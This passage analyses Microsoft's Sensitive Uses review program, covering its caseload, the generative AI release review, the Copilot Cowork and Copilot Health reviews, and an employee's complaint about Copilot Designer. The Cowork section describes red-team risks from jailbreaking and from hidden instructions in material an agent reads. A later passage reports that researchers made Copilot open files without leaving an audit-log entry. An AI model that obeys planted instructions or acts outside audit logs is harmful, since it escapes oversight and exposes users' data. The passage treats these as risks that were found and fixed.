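The IT article states that the Office of Responsible AI "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors", but Crampton wrote in 2023 that she reported to Brad Smith. Both could be true if Smith manages Crampton and the office also briefs a board committee. The article likens the office to a compass and describes the Responsible AI Council as having "its hands on the steering wheel", which suggests that senior executives set the direction but does not show that they decide individual cases.

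### What role should law play?

Crampton, Larter and Craig all called for regulation, and Craig and Kluttz agreed that oversight should depend on how people use AI. They differed more on the form of the law. Craig was willing to support a general AI act if it focused on high-risk systems, which is consistent with Crampton welcoming the European Commission's plans in 2020. Kluttz pointed to existing rules for particular applications as an alternative to one "overarching" framework. His view was closer to that of Amazon's Foster, who told the Canadian committee that sector regulators understood their own risks best. Kluttz was discussing lessons from biotechnology, however, and did not take a position on any bill.

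Craig's testimony also bears on the problem of independence. She objected to the Canadian bill's third-party audits because they would cover even low-risk systems. A narrower law could still have required outside audits of high-risk projects, the kind Microsoft reviews internally through its Sensitive Uses program. Craig also asked for more detail on how companies could demonstrate compliance, and suggested that Microsoft's existing rules gave it a starting point that many smaller organizations lacked.

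## How did the program change as generative AI spread?

Generative AI brought more cases to Sensitive Uses review and changed what they were about, but Microsoft handled most of the growth through a separate, much larger check for generative AI releases. The Sensitive Uses team also began advising engineers on new capabilities that Microsoft's policies did not yet cover.

### Growth in the caseload

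Microsoft has published running totals at irregular intervals, but no full yearly series. In January 2021, Crampton counted more than 200 reviews since July 2019. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gives a total of over 900 submissions, 300 of them from 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives over 1,900, with more than 450 from the twelve months to June 2026. The 2025 report has no case count. Subtracting each total from the next gives estimates for the periods in between:

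| Period | Cases | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | Over 200 | About 11 |
| February 2021 to December 2022 | About 400 (estimate) | About 17 |
| 2023 | 300 | 25 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550 (estimate) | About 31 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | About 38 |

The rates are approximate because most of the totals are minimums, and they assume that the 900 submissions were counted through the end of 2023. If Microsoft instead counted up to the report's publication in May 2024, the rate after that was already about 39 a month and has not risen since. Either way, the program now receives more than three times as many cases a month as it did at first. Some may not get a full review, since Kluttz's team first checks whether each project falls within the program.

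Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases, or about 210, involved generative AI, leaving about 90 other cases. The program had received roughly 200 cases a year in the previous two years, and probably few of them involved generative AI. If so, cases about older kinds of AI had fallen by about half, and the reviewers' work changed more than is apparent from the totals. Microsoft reported that the generative share rose to 77 percent in 2024.

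In 2023 reviewers of the new cases noticed that chatbots could make realistic but unfounded claims about people. For instance, a chatbot built to explain workplace benefits might answer a question about an employee's performance, although it had no information on the subject. Microsoft's remedies included limiting which questions a chatbot would answer, basing its answers on the right documents and isolating private data.

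### A separate review for generative AI releases

In 2023 Microsoft turned the general rules of its Responsible AI Standard into specific requirements for generative AI. A product team has to identify the risks, measure how often they occur and add safeguards. Experts from outside the team then examine the results and can require more work before launch.

This generative AI release review handles far more cases than Sensitive Uses review. Teams submitted more than 1,300 cases to it in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Many of the 2024 cases were updates to existing products, such as a switch to a newer model.

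To cope with the volume, Microsoft has automated part of the process. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a tool sends them the requirements for its level of risk. This should leave experts more time for harder cases, but a wrong answer could give a risky product requirements meant for a safer one. Microsoft says it has added quality checks but has not given an error rate.

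None of the three reports explains how the two counts overlap. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that the release process "integrates with" Sensitive Uses review and that teams must pick out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny, so adding the counts would presumably include some products twice. The overlap is even less clear in the 2026 report, which puts the share of agent-related cases in each count at about 30 percent.

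Even if all 450 Sensitive Uses cases were generative AI releases, they would make up only 18 percent of the 2,500. Unless single reviews often covered several releases, more than four in five generative AI releases went out without a Sensitive Uses review.

### Early guidance and the 2026 Standard

Microsoft says that its Emerging Technologies program, which Kluttz also leads, began in 2025, but that the team had already drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and AI agents in 2024. The program examines capabilities such as an assistant's memory of past conversations. The team looks for patterns in Sensitive Uses cases and consults researchers, and some of its guidance later becomes policy.

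The team also helps Microsoft prepare for regulation. Several new laws put extra duties on "high-risk" AI in fields such as healthcare, law enforcement and biometric identification. Because the Sensitive Uses criteria cover many of the same uses, Microsoft treats the reviews as an "early indicator" that a system may fall into one of these legal categories. Microsoft has also added Restricted Uses to match the practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits.

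More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild the Responsible AI Standard in 2026. It now has a chapter for developers, covering Microsoft's own technology and its custom work for customers, and one for deployers, covering other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses or offers to the public. Some developer requirements always apply, while others apply only in certain scenarios, such as agents or the most advanced models, so Microsoft can update the scenario-specific ones without rewriting the whole document.

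The developer and deployer chapters both include Sensitive Uses review. Developers must first "know" their technology, which includes finding any capability or use that calls for further assessment. Deployers must check whether an outside application would be a Restricted or Sensitive Use. They cannot go ahead with a Restricted Use, and a Sensitive Use goes to review. The deployer rule extends the program's reach, since Microsoft had no deployer chapter before.

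Microsoft can also use the scenario requirements to turn recurring problems into rules. One set, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires product teams to discourage emotional entanglement and give young people extra protection. Despite the similar name, it is a written policy, not a form of Sensitive Uses review. It addresses a kind of psychological harm that reviewers might otherwise have had to consider case by case.

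### The Copilot Cowork review

More than 30 percent of the Sensitive Uses cases in 2025–26 concerned AI agents, including "computer use agents", which operate software much as a person does. Microsoft's main example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other tasks in a customer's Microsoft 365 software.

The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, specialists who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. They identified four main risks:

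- users tricking the agent into ignoring its safety rules
- attackers hiding instructions in material that the agent reads
- harmful content
- inaccurate or unreliable work

The product team then ran its own tests. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" in these areas but gives no scores or basis for comparison.

Cowork can use only the data and functions that its user has permission to use. It also flags suspected hidden instructions and notifies recipients that AI helped write a message. Users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless their original request gave permission. In an attack, an agent with advance permission to send email might therefore send the wrong email without another check.

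Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees or to profile people by protected characteristics. Such uses closely resemble the problem reviewers found in 2023 with the workplace benefits chatbot. Reviewers may have been applying a precedent, although Microsoft does not make the connection.

Microsoft first offered Cowork through its Frontier early-access program in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. That gave the team about three months to learn from a smaller group of users.

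### Why did an office assistant qualify?

Microsoft says it reviewed Cowork because the product has "agentic capabilities". This does not match any of the three criteria, which all concern harm to people. Perhaps the reviewers thought that autonomy made such harm foreseeable. For example, a manager could use the agent to help decide whom to dismiss, or an attacker could use it to expose private messages. The ban on evaluating employees suggests that the reviewers had considered the first possibility.

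More likely, Microsoft now treats some new capabilities as reason enough for review. It did something similar in 2024, when it cited the "novel risks" of voice and audio as the reason for reviewing Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to the Copilot chatbot. The team then blocked any output that strayed too far from the approved voices, so that the system could not mimic a real person. The 2026 Standard also tells developers to look for capabilities, as well as uses, that need further assessment.

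If this is right, the program has in effect gained a fourth criterion, and part of the rise in cases may come from the program's wider scope. The change would also depart from Crampton's 2021 argument that risk depends on how people use a system. It is reasonable for a general-purpose agent, since no reviewer can foresee everything users will ask of it. But Microsoft's published criteria do not reflect the change, and an engineer who relied on them might not realize that an office assistant needed reporting.

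### The Copilot Health review

Copilot Health fits the criteria much more easily. It is a section of the Copilot chatbot where people can ask health questions and add their medical records and data from wearable devices. Bad advice could injure someone, and Microsoft says it reviewed the product because health information is sensitive.

The product team and the Office of Responsible AI focused on two risks. The first was that answers might not come from credible medical sources. To reduce this risk, the team ranked sources using a framework from the National Academy of Medicine and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

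The other risk was that users would leave out important information. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot. Copilot Health therefore asks follow-up questions, with the user's consent.

Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate the product. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States, the group with which it had done its user research. The release was more cautious than Cowork's, but Microsoft's account omits how often the answers were wrong. It also does not discuss privacy as a risk, although users can upload their health records.

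Microsoft had been more forthcoming about an earlier review of a medical tool, Smart Impression, which drafts summaries for radiologists. It reported that by the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. These figures give outsiders a result to judge, though they don't measure accuracy, since a busy doctor can miss a mistake.

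### From staffing to continuous governance

Crampton's public emphasis shifted over the same period. In her May 2023 post for Microsoft, she listed three essentials: committed leaders, an inclusive governance structure with practical guidelines, and investment in people. She described responsible AI as "a practice and a culture".

When Crampton defended closing the Ethics & Society team, she also pointed to "critical new investments" in the team behind Azure OpenAI Service. She said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI. According to Microsoft, that number had passed 400 by the end of 2023.

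Those numbers counter the charge that Microsoft was abandoning the work, but they don't resolve the concern that it had lost an independent voice. Specialists inside a product group may have more influence over a product's design, but they also answer to the managers who want to ship it. The figures also don't show how many people review Sensitive Uses cases, so it is impossible to tell whether staffing has kept up with the caseload.

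In a 2025 foreword with Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, Crampton promised "more flexible and agile risk management techniques". In the 2026 foreword, which she signed alone, she called responsible AI "not a one-time exercise but a continuous discipline". Microsoft's accompanying post, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), argues that organizations need to watch and test their AI systems and intervene in them, "not just assess them before deployment".

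The change makes sense because an agent can behave differently as it gains memory, tools and access to other systems, so a review before release covers only its starting point. Microsoft also had a practical lesson when outside researchers found a way to make Copilot open files without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. The company fixed the fault, searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence of harm to customers.

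The shift leaves the role of Sensitive Uses review less certain. Neither the 2023 post nor the 2026 one mentions the program by name. The 2022 Standard required teams to check for Sensitive Uses at least once a year, but the 2026 report does not indicate whether that rule still applies or how often reviewers re-examine a product after release.

### Shane Jones's complaint

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, has publicly accused the Office of Responsible AI of failing to act on his warning about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. He began testing the product in November 2023 and told the office and the executives in charge of it that it could produce violent and other harmful images, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Jones said Microsoft did not address the problem and later asked him to take down an open letter about it.

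In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He considered himself a whistleblower and had also met Senate staff, according to Fortune (2024). His letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), went to the board committee that hears reports from Microsoft's responsible AI leaders. He was especially worried that the tool added harmful content to innocent requests, and in his letter to the regulator he gave the prompt "car accident" as an example, The Durango Herald reported.

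Microsoft replied that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for such problems. In a statement carried by techyes, it also said it had arranged meetings with product leaders and the Office of Responsible AI to review his reports.

The two accounts could both be true, because Microsoft could have held the meetings and still left the fault in place. CNBC reproduced Jones's results, which supports his claim about the product but does not show what the office did with his warning. It is unclear whether Copilot Designer went through Sensitive Uses review. The complaint is better evidence of how the office handles problems after release than of how it judges new cases.

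Two months later Microsoft published an outside test of Microsoft Designer, another image tool. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had tried to make it illustrate false political stories, and 12 percent of the 275 images were problematic. After Microsoft improved the safeguards, a retest found 3.6 percent. The disclosure was useful but did not address the violent images Jones had reported. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns.

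### The missing outcomes

None of Microsoft's three transparency reports gives the number of Sensitive Uses cases it refused or the number it approved with conditions. The reports also omit how many projects their teams withdrew, how many went to the expert panel and how many turned out not to need review. Conditions are probably common, since Microsoft wrote in 2025 that reviews end in requirements that "often go beyond" its general rules, but there is no similar clue about refusals.

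The examples do not fill this gap. The reports describe five Sensitive Uses reviews at length: Copilot for Security (a tool for cybersecurity analysts) and the four products discussed above. All five products were Microsoft's own, and all were released after review. Yet nearly 30 percent of the 2025–26 cases, or about 130, were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were in financial services. The California police request was also a customer case, and Microsoft is most likely to lose a sale when it refuses a request of this kind.

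Publishing totals would not reveal customers' names or unreleased products, and Microsoft already publishes this kind of breakdown for security. The 2026 report sorts more than 600 AI safety and security cases from 2025 by result. Of these, 28 percent were not vulnerabilities and 13 percent involved harm that came from AI.
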